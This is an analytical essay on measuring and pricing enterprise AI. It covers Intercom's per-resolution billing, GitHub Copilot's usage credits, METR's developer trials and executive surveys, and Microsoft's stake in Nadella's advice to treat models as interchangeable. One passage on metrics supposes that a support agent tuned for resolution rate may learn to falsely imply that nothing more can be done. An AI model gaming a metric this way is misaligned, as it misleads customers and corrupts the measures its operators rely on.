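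Tasks also move from one group to the other. The best agent failed on more than 97 per cent of the freelance projects in October 2025 and on less than 59 per cent a year later. If a future model completes 99 per cent of them, the next model can improve on it very little, and Nadella's advice will apply to those projects too. By then, companies will be trying the strongest models on longer jobs that nobody gives to an agent today.

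## Whether outcomes can be measured and priced

A company that wants to pay only for the capability it needs has to know how often a model succeeds and what each success is worth. In his December essay, Nadella writes that every AI system a company deploys should produce a real-world outcome that somebody can verify. The company's evals should measure that outcome, using records of actual runs and user feedback.

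Although much can still go wrong, customer support should be one of the easier places to measure and price outcomes, because companies already count their cases and some sellers of AI agents charge for each case the agent resolves.

### What counts as a success, and who gets the credit

Intercom, which makes customer-service software, sells an AI agent called Fin for 99 cents an "outcome". According to Fin's pricing page, a case counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help, which includes not replying for 24 hours. If someone who was charged twice gets a useless answer and gives up in annoyance, Intercom therefore still bills for a resolution, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the case to a person. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation, but apparently not if the customer phones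 instead.

Nadella's advice works well here. The company can write a stricter definition for its own eval, such as that the refund arrived and the customer didn't contact it again through any channel within 30 days. Such a definition is harder to write for a market report or a legal opinion, where two managers may disagree about what makes one good.

The next problem is deciding how much of a success to credit to the AI. Under Fin's rules, a case can still count as resolved if an employee joins the conversation after Fin has answered and the customer hasn't asked for more help, even though the employee may have done the useful part.

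A correct answer may also make no difference to the company. Suppose a support desk gets 10,000 cases a month and spends $10 of staff time on each case its staff handle. An AI agent resolves 6,000 of them and seems to save $60,000. If 1,500 of those customers would have found the answer on the old help page, the real saving is $45,000. An eval won't show this because it tests whether an answer is right, not what would have happened without it. To find out, the desk would have to send a random tenth of its customers to the old system for a month and compare them with the rest. Nadella's five steps don't include such a comparison.

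Credit matters much less when a company only wants to choose between two models, because both benefit equally from the easy cases. In a passage that Estrada quotes, Nadella describes the "true economic test" as whether a company can swap models and get a better or cheaper outcome. The company can test this with an eval, but a good score doesn't settle the harder question of whether it should have bought AI at all.

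### The cost of checking and the wait for results

Suppose a supervisor who costs $30 an hour needs three minutes to read a conversation and look up the customer's account. Each check costs $1.50, which is more than Fin charges for the case. The desk could check 400 random cases a month for $600 and estimate its true success rate to within about five percentage points. That would be enough to detect a very bad month. To detect a two-point difference between two models, it would need to check about 4,600 cases per model, at a total cost of nearly $14,000.

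Reusing past cases in evals spreads some of this cost, but new cases have no verified answers, so someone still has to check a sample of them.

Software teams have struggled to check code as fast as they produce it. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers' gains had lasted, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per proposed change had all grown several times faster than the gains. AI may not have caused all of this, since the teams may also have taken on harder work. But a company that measured only how much code its developers produced would have missed these problems, which create work for reviewers and for whoever has to fix the faults.

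Other results take too long to arrive. A customer who gets a poor answer in March may cancel a subscription the following January, by which time the desk has probably changed its model several times. PYMNTS's *The Enterprise AI Payback Curve* (August 2026) reports that large firms are increasing their AI spending despite a payback period of five to six years. Nadella wants each run to improve the next one, and a result that takes years can't do that. The desk could use an early sign, such as repeat contacts within 30 days, but it would first have to show that these predict cancellations, which takes at least a year of data.

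### Scoring well and missing the point

A measure can also become unreliable once money depends on it. Intercom sells a version of Fin that talks to potential buyers. It charges $9.99 when Fin classifies a person as meeting the customer's criteria for a sales lead and 99 cents when it doesn't. The customer writes the criteria, which limits the risk, and nothing suggests that Intercom abuses the arrangement. Still, in every doubtful case Intercom earns about ten times as much if Fin classifies the person as a lead. The customer wants sales, but those also depend on the product, the price and the salesperson, and they come too late for Intercom to bill for them by the conversation.

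An AI system can drift in the same direction without anyone intending it. If engineers tune a support agent to raise its resolution rate, the agent may learn to imply that nothing more can be done, because customers who believe this stop writing.

Researchers have trouble finding good measures too. *Evolving with AI* (2026) combines a survey of programmers with logs of their work and uses the number of characters they typed as a stand-in for productivity. The count grew by 587 characters a month among AI users and by 75 among non-users, and 82.3 per cent of those surveyed said AI tools had made them more productive. But by this measure, a programmer who types 500 unnecessary lines is more productive than one who fixes a fault by deleting 500.

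Nadella told Stratechery in June that a company's private evals shouldn't stay fixed, because each day's failures show what to change in them. Regular changes make a test harder to game, but they also make scores from different months harder to compare, so a company would need to keep some old cases unchanged and hidden from whoever tunes the system.

### Trials with programmers

Many companies skip all this and ask their staff whether AI helps. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has produced the clearest evidence that their answers can be wrong.

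*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 16 developers. They listed 246 real tasks on well-known software projects they regularly contributed to, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, but tasks took 19 per cent longer with it. Afterwards they still believed that AI had saved them time, and on average they overestimated its effect by about 40 percentage points.

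The size of the slowdown is uncertain because the trial had so few developers, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2 to 39 per cent. The tools are also nearly two years old, so the trial is a poor guide to what AI does for programmers today. The finding that developers misjudged the tools' effect on their work is more likely to last. An employer who relied on their estimates would have recorded a good return on tools that slowed its developers down.

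Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI for developers who had been in the first trial and 4 per cent less for new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks for fear of having to do them without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put people off. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, which made their recorded times unreliable.

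The true saving was therefore probably larger than the trial's estimate. As AI becomes more useful, its returns become harder to measure, because fewer people are willing to work without it for comparison.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. The two measures differ partly because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher who builds a chart viewer in one hour instead of ten has worked ten times as fast, but the viewer may be worth only an hour's pay.

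Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. About 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part, so enthusiasts may also be overrepresented in the sample.

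Trials elsewhere have been more favourable to AI. The economists whose company surveys appear below cite studies in which customer-support agents at a software firm made large gains, people finished writing assignments faster, and software developers completed more tasks. AI can clearly improve particular kinds of work, but it is hard for a buyer to know whether its own work is among them.

### What executives report

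The largest survey shows little effect on whole companies so far. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks helped to recruit most of them, which makes false respondents unlikely. The survey found that 69 per cent of the firms used AI, but 89 per cent of executives said it had not affected sales per employee over the past three years. Executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent on average over the next three years, and American executives expected 2.25 per cent.

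Executives who reported "no effect" may have missed a small one. If a firm's sales per employee rise or fall by 5 per cent in a normal year, nobody will notice a change of half a per cent from AI. The executives themselves used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

Finance chiefs were more positive in another survey from the same months. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked nearly 750 of them how much AI had raised productivity in 2025, and the average answer was 1.8 per cent. The researchers also asked how much AI had changed revenue and staff numbers. The productivity gain they calculated from those answers was only about 0.8 per cent in finance and other highly skilled services, and about 0.4 per cent in manufacturing, construction and less skilled services.

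Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably reflects results that haven't yet reached revenue and better quality that customers haven't yet paid for. Managers may also overestimate how much AI helps, as programmers did in METR's trial. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Even the lower figures rest on the finance chiefs' own judgement of what AI had caused, so they can't replace a trial.

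Small gains can still matter, since AI spending averages only $2,068 per employee in the Atlanta Fed's figures for 2026. If a firm has sales of $200,000 per employee, a 2.25 per cent productivity gain brings in another $4,500 per employee a year. The firm makes a small profit on its AI spending if it keeps half of that after other costs, and loses money if it keeps 30 per cent. With returns this close to break-even, a company that misjudges its productivity gain by one percentage point can reach the wrong conclusion about its whole AI budget.

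Both surveys also predate the much stronger models of late 2026, so returns may have improved since. Baslandze and colleagues found that gains were most often associated with efforts to create new products or serve customers better, and less with cutting costs. If that continues, much of AI's value will come from results that are hard to test with a set of past cases.

### Who pays when things go wrong

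The way a company pays for AI decides who bears the cost of two different surprises:

| Pricing | If cases need more computing than expected | If the AI fails |
|---|---|---|
| Per seat | The seller pays for it | The customer has already paid |
| By usage | The customer pays for it | The customer pays for the attempt |
| Per outcome | The seller pays for it | The seller gets nothing for the attempt |

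Suppose the support desk with 10,000 cases a month can pay for an AI agent in one of three ways. It can pay $300 a month for each of its 20 staff, a metered charge that comes to 60 cents for a typical case, or $1 for each case the agent resolves. The agent tries every case first and resolves 6,000 in an ordinary month, so the bill is $6,000 under each option. The seller spends 20 cents on computing for each case, or $2,000 a month.

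| Month | Cases resolved | Seat bill | Usage bill | Outcome bill | Staff cost of the other cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $40,000 |
| Each case takes three times the computing | 6,000 | $6,000 | $18,000 | $6,000 | $40,000 |
| The agent does badly | 3,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $3,000 | $70,000 |
| The desk improves its help articles | 9,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $9,000 | $10,000 |

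When cases need more computing, the desk pays $12,000 more under usage pricing. Under the other two, its bill stays the same and the seller's computing costs rise to $6,000, which is everything it earns from the desk. (If the desk simply got twice as many cases, its outcome bill would double along with its usage bill.)

Outcome pricing protects the desk less than it seems to. In the bad month it cuts the bill by $3,000, but staff costs rise by $30,000. The seller doesn't compensate the desk for the extra staff costs, or for a wrong answer that drives a customer away.

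Charging per resolution also gives the seller a reason to give up early. Suppose the agent has a one-in-ten chance of resolving a difficult case, and trying would cost the seller 20 cents. With a $1 fee, the seller can expect to earn only 10 cents from the attempt, so it would rather pass the case to a person. The desk would want the agent to try, because a one-in-ten chance of saving $10, minus the $1 fee, is worth 90 cents. Usage pricing has the opposite fault, since the seller earns more when the agent takes longer than it needs to.

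The last row is closest to Nadella's objection. He told Stratechery that outcome-based pricing "is also called royalty", and that a customer with a great outcome doesn't necessarily want to share it. In this row, the desk rewrote its help articles and the seller collected another $3,000 as a result. The desk still gains, because its staff costs fall by $30,000, but it would have kept the whole saving under usage pricing.

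### What Microsoft and GitHub charge

When Stratechery asked in June whether software companies would combine seats with usage charges, Nadella answered "100%". He expects seats to survive because customers need a predictable budget, but he now describes a seat as a set of usage entitlements, meaning that the monthly fee buys a certain amount of AI work and the customer pays for anything beyond it. He would be "thrilled" to see some outcome pricing, but he mainly expects sellers to include the marginal cost of software in their prices.

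He also expects usage charges to make customers more careful. He said Microsoft went more than ten years without raising the price of Microsoft 365 because the cost of running it kept falling. Agents cost too much to run for that, he argued, so customers will look for savings. His example was an agent Microsoft had shown with the farm cooperative Land O'Lakes, where a model about a hundredth of the size had delivered the same outcome. A customer who pays by usage benefits directly from switching to the smaller model. If the customer paid by outcome, the seller could keep the saving until a competitor forced it to cut the price.

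GitHub, which Microsoft owns, had already announced its own pricing change on 27 April (Foley, 2026, *GitHub Copilot to Move to Usage-Based Pricing in June*). Under the old pricing, a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost a Copilot user the same amount. GitHub (2026) said it had been absorbing much of the growing cost of inference and that this was "no longer sustainable". From 1 June, every plan included a monthly allowance of credits. Users spend these credits on input, output and cached tokens at each model's listed price.

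Copilot Business still costs $19 a user each month and includes $19 of credits, and Copilot Enterprise still costs $39 and includes $39. Suggestions that complete a line of code remain free. Under the old system, users who ran out of requests could continue with a cheaper model. Now their employer either pays for more credits or stops them at a limit, which it can set for the whole company, a department or one person.

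A company can also pool its credits. With 100 developers on the Business plan, it has $1,900 a month to share. If ten of them use $100 each and the other 90 use $10 each, the pool covers everything. With separate allowances, the ten heavy users would have cost an extra $810. GitHub softened the change by giving existing Business customers $30 of credits per user each month from June to August. A company with 100 developers that used all $3,000 in August would have paid an extra $1,100 in September for the same amount of work.

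GitHub gives customers tools to control their spending, but its pricing does not depend on whether the code works. A developer whose agent spends three hours on a failed change uses up credits just as quickly as one whose agent succeeds.

Economic theory offers some support for selling AI in prepaid budgets. In a model by Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025), in *The Economics of Large Language Models*, one seller faces customers who differ in how much they value a task and how many tasks they have. The seller can't observe either. If more tokens improve each result by less and less, according to a standard formula, the seller needs only one number for each customer:

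θ = w × s^(1 − α − β)

Here w is the value of a task, s is the number of tasks, and α and β measure how much the result improves with extra tokens read and written. Suppose α and β add up to 0.5, so that θ is w times the square root of s. A law firm with 100 tasks worth $40 each and a shop with 400 tasks worth $20 each both have a θ of 400. They would use the same total number of tokens and gain the same amount in the efficient case, so the seller can offer them the same contract without learning how either business works.

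In the revised version, *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*, the seller's best contract is a committed budget, which the customer spends on tokens priced at marginal cost. Bergemann and colleagues see parallels to their results in Anthropic's, OpenAI's and GitHub's plans. The model helps explain why a seller may not need to measure outcomes. But it assumes that customers know what each task is worth to them and how much additional tokens will improve the result, and many companies don't know this.

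### Paying for each resolved case

Intercom takes more of the risk. "We're charging when we did the work properly," its co-founder Des Traynor said in Tech Disruptors' *Intercom Co-Founder on Outcome-Based AI Pricing Model* (2026). In March, Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) reported that more than 7,000 teams used Fin, which resolved an average of 67 per cent of their cases. Intercom said the rate had risen every month even though Fin was handling harder questions.

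At that rate, the desk with 10,000 cases would pay $6,633 a month. It would also pay for seats if its staff used Intercom's own software. Macha, a competitor, lists Intercom's seats at $29 to $132 a month each, so ten seats on the $85 plan would bring the total to $7,483. Many customers therefore pay partly by seat, even in this well-known example of outcome pricing.

The 67 per cent includes customers who stopped replying, and Intercom doesn't say in its announcement how many did. If 1,000 of the desk's 6,700 resolved cases were people who had given up, it would be paying $1.16 for each real resolution instead of 99 cents, which is still cheap. It would cost the desk more if 500 of those customers phoned instead, because their calls would take up $5,000 of staff time.

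In March, Intercom also began charging for some cases that Fin doesn't resolve alone. It now charges 99 cents when Fin follows a procedure that the customer designed to end with a person, such as collecting the details of a disputed payment and passing them to an employee for approval. Intercom argues that Fin still saves the employee time. Suppose the desk sends 1,000 cases a month through such procedures and each saves eight minutes, worth $4. The desk would pay $990 and save $4,000 worth of employee time, so the charge can be reasonable. But it would be paying for a completed step and would have to work out for itself what that step was worth. As agents take on more complicated work that people have to approve, sellers will probably find it harder to charge only for finished results.

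### How customers buy now

Usage pricing is far more common than outcome pricing among the companies that publish figures. It brings in most of Anthropic's revenue, and GitHub has moved all of its Copilot plans to it, except some annual subscriptions that haven't expired. Nobody seems to have published a market-wide figure for outcome pricing. The clearest case is customer support, where each job is short, similar to thousands of others and easy to count. Companies will buy this way when a seller offers it, as Intercom's 7,000 teams do, but that count doesn't measure how much of their AI spending is priced by outcome.

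Customers who pay by usage can still judge what they buy by its results, and some are starting to. *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's global survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 32 per cent of respondents' organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it with AI coding tools. A company making that choice has a definite result in mind and a price to compare it with. The share of large organisations using AI agents widely also rose from 27 to 40 per cent in a year, but this measures adoption rather than success.

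Most companies seem to be at an earlier stage. Executives told Peck (2026, *AI's anti-change agents*) that businesses were spending billions of dollars on access to AI tools but that most hadn't worked out what to do next. A Deloitte report from the same month, covered by Hale (2026, *'The progress is real'*), found that some firms were finally seeing a return but didn't know what had produced it. Those firms have a reason to keep spending, but they can't yet tell which token spending to cut.

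## What Microsoft gains if customers accept the argument

Nadella tells companies to treat models as interchangeable and keep looking for cheaper ones. Microsoft sells most of what they need to do that. It rents out the computers, offers more than 11,000 models in its catalogue, according to CRN, and sells the software that connects a model to a customer's files and rules.

Several writers have pointed out how well the advice suits Nadella. In *Microsoft's CEO thinks AI's future depends on a single outcome*, published by Windows Central the day after the December essay, Hunt (2026) finds the argument strong but also "a convenient approach for the company that offers Copilot". Nadella's June essay on AI ecosystems had drawn the same response. In *Nadella Argues AI's Next Battleground Is the Ecosystem*, Waters (2026) called its central sentence "a warning, a pitch and a map of Microsoft's preferred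 future".

### Cheap models and the price of the platform

Economists call two goods complements when people use them together, like printers and ink. If one gets cheaper, people buy more of the other. Microsoft grew rich this way in the PC era. Competition between manufacturers pushed down the price of computers, and most new PCs came with a Windows licence.

In AI, the model is one complement and the platform around it is the other. The platform includes the computers, the harness and the connections to company data. Suppose 100 companies want an AI system that needs both, and the most each would pay is spread evenly between zero and $100. The platform costs its owner nothing extra per customer and has no rival, so the owner picks the price that earns it the most:

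| | Model price | Platform price | Customer pays | Buyers | Platform revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant model | $40 | $30 | $70 | 30 | $900 |
| Many interchangeable models | $10 | $45 | $55 | 45 | $2,025 |

When the model becomes $30 cheaper, the platform's owner raises its own price by $15, so customers save only $15. The owner's revenue more than doubles. If the platforms were interchangeable and one model dominated, the model's developer would gain instead. unhypedai's *Satya Nadella Has Seen That the Frontier Model Story Is Becoming Untenable* makes this point about Microsoft, which would depend too heavily on its model suppliers if they collected most of the value.

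Windows could benefit too. Nadella told Stratechery in June that running models on the PC, without a cloud bill, would be the biggest attraction of a Windows machine for companies. A new reason to buy PCs would help Microsoft, whose revenue from devices and from Windows licences sold to PC makers fell 22 per cent in the September quarter, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026).

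### Reasons for Microsoft to want more spending on tokens

Microsoft also sells tokens through Azure, so it can lose revenue when customers economise. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, a company that switches from using the large model for everything to perfect routing cuts its bill from $400 to $58. If it buys through Azure, Microsoft and the model's developer lose $342 in revenue between them. The company would have to process nearly seven times as many claims to make up the difference.

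The developers of the strongest models are large Azure customers. CRN reports that nearly 90 per cent of Microsoft's cloud revenue in the year to June 2026 came from customers other than frontier model companies, which leaves more than $21 billion from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026), an AI-assisted German news report, puts OpenAI's payments to Microsoft at $10 billion in the September quarter alone. If that unconfirmed figure is right and all of the money was for cloud services, OpenAI provided about 16 per cent of Microsoft's cloud revenue that quarter.

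OpenAI matters even more to future sales. In autumn 2025 it agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, CIO Dive reported. By the end of June 2026, Microsoft's commercial customers had signed contracts for $678 billion of services it had yet to deliver. This backlog was 84 per cent larger than a year earlier, but only 25 per cent larger without OpenAI, which implies that OpenAI accounted for at least $215 billion of it, or nearly a third. OpenAI has to pay for these services partly by selling tokens, so the largest known customer commitment to Microsoft would become riskier if too many customers switched to small models from other developers.

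Microsoft also owns part of both OpenAI and Anthropic. In the June quarter, its stake in Anthropic produced a $3.2 billion gain, which accounted for 33 cents of its $4.81 in earnings per share, or about 7 per cent, according to Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026). In the September quarter, its OpenAI investment brought a net gain of $207 million, after a loss of $3.09 billion a year earlier. Net income rose 32 per cent, but only 18 per cent without the effect of OpenAI. Nadella told Stratechery that Microsoft is an operating company and that investment is "more of an accident". Even so, Microsoft's shareholders benefit when these two developers can charge high prices for their models.

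Finally, Microsoft has to fill its data centres. It spent more than $145 billion on equipment and buildings in the year to June, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue*. When CNN asked Nadella in July whether AI was a bubble, he said its productivity gains had to produce growth across the whole economy, or "we're not going to have this movie end well" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN*).

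Microsoft's interests therefore conflict over how much a customer should spend on each task, but they align on customers finding more tasks for AI. A company that uses a tenth as many tokens per claim but gives AI 20 times as much work would be a better customer for both Azure and the platform. Nadella describes this future when he mentions the Jevons paradox.

### Who gets the scarce chips

Microsoft uses some of its chips itself, which gives it another reason to economise. In June, Nadella told Stratechery that he divides computing between renting it to Azure customers, running Microsoft's own applications, and research. He had decided against building mainly for one model company because he expected OpenAI and Anthropic to build their own data centres over time. He wanted many smaller customers, served by data centres around the world.

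Microsoft was also declining to rent bare processors to "Neolabs", the newer AI laboratories, although Nadella said this would have easily raised Azure's revenue in the short term. In January, Azure's results were about 0.1 per cent below expectations after Microsoft gave more computing capacity to its own research and applications. Nadella defended that choice by saying he also had to think about where the company would be ten quarters later.

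Thompson, the interviewer, suggested that Azure customers might feel they were competing with their own supplier. Nadella answered that he didn't want to disappoint them, especially the large companies. Seven weeks later, according to Stanciuc, Microsoft executives told Business Insider that the company was so short of computing capacity that it supplied Copilot before Azure customers. Microsoft was raising its cloud sales quotas by 30 per cent at the time.

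While chips are this scarce, advising people to use smaller models costs Microsoft little. Suppose it has 100 chips and Copilot needs 60 of them. Azure customers want to rent 60 chips at $4 an hour each, but only 40 are available. If a smaller model halves Copilot's needs, Microsoft can rent out 20 more chips and earn an extra $80 an hour, while the other ten freed chips stand idle. An Azure customer who switches to a smaller model also frees chips, which someone else is waiting to rent. Once nobody is waiting, Microsoft loses revenue whenever a customer saves money by renting fewer chips.

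### What the MAI models are for

Microsoft released seven of its own MAI models in June. Nadella gave Stratechery several reasons for building them. Microsoft wants models that it controls from start to finish and can license to customers, who would train them further on their own data. It also wants the most efficient model for each of its products. Finally, Microsoft designs chips, and he thinks a company can't design AI chips well unless it builds models to run on them.

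The models also make Microsoft less dependent on OpenAI, whose technology it can use until 2032. When Copilot uses an outside model, part of what Microsoft pays can be the developer's profit, which Microsoft keeps if it uses an MAI model instead. Microsoft's claims for these models are mostly about cost. On the July call, Nadella said that MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, combined with Microsoft's own security harness, did better than Anthropic's Mythos at half the cost. Since the harness was part of the test, the result doesn't show that the model alone is better.

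The MAI models also weaken his claim that every model is substitutable. Thompson suggested that the deepest kind of customisation, in which a company trains a model inside a simulation of its own work, was possible only with MAI models. "That's correct," Nadella said, adding that customers could also tune an open-weight model elsewhere and bring it into Copilot. But a company that trains an MAI model this way will find it harder to leave Microsoft than one that only sends requests to a model.

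Nadella also said that training models to route requests automatically was among the biggest pieces of work at Microsoft. When Microsoft routes requests between its own models and outside ones, it is like a broker who recommends funds and also runs some of them. Suppose an MAI model and an outside model both settle 95 per cent of claims correctly, and the customer pays 6 cents a claim either way. If MAI costs Microsoft 2 cents a claim and the outside model costs it 5, Microsoft earns four times as much by choosing MAI. The customer loses nothing as long as the two models are equally accurate, but Microsoft would still earn more from MAI if MAI were slightly less accurate.

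### The ecosystem claim and token capital

In his June essay, Nadella connects the cost argument to a wider goal of building "a frontier ecosystem, not just a frontier model", so that value reaches every company, industry and country (quoted in The Tribune's *Building a frontier ecosystem over models essential for global economic value*). He argues that it would be politically unacceptable for all the value to go to a few models. Battelle (2026), in *Will AI Ever Become a True Platform?*, reads this as a rebuke to Anthropic and OpenAI, and notes that the plan "conveniently" requires companies to rely on firms like Microsoft.

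Nadella's standard is that a platform should "enable more value on top than is captured inside". Battelle traces this to the "Gates Line", named after Microsoft's co-founder, under which a true platform creates more value than it extracts. If customers gain $500 from what they build on a platform and pay its owner $100, they keep $400 and the platform passes. It would also pass if the owner took $249. A model developer passes too if a customer pays it $20 for work worth $50. The standard is so easy to meet that passing it doesn't show that a platform treats its customers better than a model developer does.

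Nadella thinks each company in such an ecosystem should own token capital. e-Literate's *Satya Nadella’s Insights on the Future of Organic Intelligence (OI)* (2026) describes a "cognitive loop" in which people and AI systems help a company learn. Nadella told Stratechery that a company needs "some set of weights", or trained parameters, of its own, and that sending requests to somebody else's model doesn't create token capital. He thought private evals might be the most important intellectual property a firm creates.

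A company's evals and tuned model are worth less to it if it can't use them elsewhere. Suppose it owns both, but moving to another platform means spending $150,000 to rebuild the data connections and permissions. Over three years, Microsoft could charge almost $50,000 a year more than an equally good rival before switching would save the company money. A careful customer would extend Nadella's lock-in test from models to the platform by checking whether its eval results stay the same after a move.

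### Arrow's paradox and Nadella's

In July, Nadella argued that companies using AI pay for tokens and also hand over "the proprietary knowledge you must reveal to make that intelligence useful" (quoted by poppastring). By contrast, he said, when a customer bought a copy of Word, the seller learned nothing about the contracts the customer wrote with it.

Nadella calls this the Reverse Information Paradox, after a problem the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. According to PPC Land's *Nadella says using AI models forces firms to leak their own know-how*, Arrow was asking why free markets invest too little in research and invention. The seller of an idea has to reveal it before a buyer can judge its worth, but a buyer who has seen it no longer needs to pay.

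| | Arrow | Nadella |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives knowledge away | The seller | The buyer |
| When | Before the sale | While using the product |
| What goes wrong | The buyer can take the idea for free | The supplier learns from the buyer's work and can use it to serve others |
| Remedy | Patents | Customer control over what the AI system learns |

According to Kanchwala, Nadella is most concerned about "intelligence exhaust", which includes employees' prompts, records of the tools agents use, and above all the corrections people make when a model gets something wrong. If an accounts clerk keeps telling a model that one retailer's invoices always omit the discount, the corrections record knowledge that only the clerk had. Nadella also objects to AI companies that claim fair use when they train on public data and learn from their customers, yet restrict others from training on their models'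 outputs.

Arrow's problem is harder to escape than Nadella's, because Arrow's seller can't let the buyer judge an idea without revealing it. A model has to read a company's documents to answer questions about them, but answering doesn't change its parameters. The supplier learns something lasting only if it or its staff keep and use the records. A contract can forbid that, though the customer can't easily check whether the supplier is complying. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines doesn't have to send the records to anyone.

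Companies can also gain from sharing their corrections with a model's supplier. Suppose 100 companies each spend $50,000 correcting a model's mistakes on the same standard tax form, and the supplier trains on all the corrections. Each company gives away $50,000 of work and benefits from $5 million of it. Sharing is a bad deal only for a company whose corrections reveal something its rivals don't know, such as how it prices an unusual risk. Nadella's warning applies to that kind of knowledge, and much office work involves very little of it.

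Nadella's remedy has five parts: control, capability, choice, cost and "compound", his word for a learning loop that builds up value inside the firm. Under "capability", companies would train models within their own "tenant", a customer's private area in a cloud service, and Microsoft rents out these areas. Singh, in *Nadella's Half-Drawn Ledger*, considers the analysis sound but notes that no chief executive has more to lose if companies' knowledge ends up outside his company's cloud. On the July call, Nadella predicted that customers would increasingly choose suppliers that prove they don't use company knowledge for their own benefit. Microsoft, which already stores many companies' email and documents, would have to offer the same proof.

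### Testing an interested argument

Nadella could be right even though Microsoft gains if customers accept his argument. In *Satya's Convenient Truth*, Ojha jokes that Nadella's line about ecosystems is an excellent one for Microsoft's chief executive, then says he is "probably right". A seller's motive is a reason to check the evidence. Advice deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interest, and OpenAI, which sells tokens, gave businesses similar advice in July.

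Singh suggests asking which parts of the argument "survive when the messenger changes". The advice to match the model to the task survives, because a company can test it on its own claims with any supplier's models. The advice to keep evals and traces private also survives. Neither implies that a company should keep its evals and traces on Microsoft's platform. A company could accept everything Nadella says about cost and still run its system on a rival's cloud or its own machines.

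Comparing customers' bills with Microsoft's costs would show who gains from cheaper inference. Suppose Microsoft's cost for a Copilot task falls from 10 cents to 4, and the customer's price falls from 20 cents to 17. The customer has received half of the saving. GitHub Copilot customers pay by usage, so they see the saving from a cheaper model directly. When customers pay a flat fee per seat, Microsoft keeps the whole saving until it lowers the fee or includes more work in it. Microsoft has announced large cuts in its inference costs for several office products, but it hasn't published figures on how much of the saving reached customers.

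Only the customer's eval can test whether a small model settles claims badly. Even if Microsoft kept all the savings, that would not prove it does. The customer can use the same eval to check Microsoft's automatic router, by running a sample of the router's requests through the models it didn't choose. If the router often picks an MAI model when another model does better for the same price, Microsoft is putting its own interests ahead of the customer's.

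Microsoft had no chips to spare in October. If it gives the same advice once it has idle processors and each customer's saving reduces its revenue, customers will have a much better reason to believe it.
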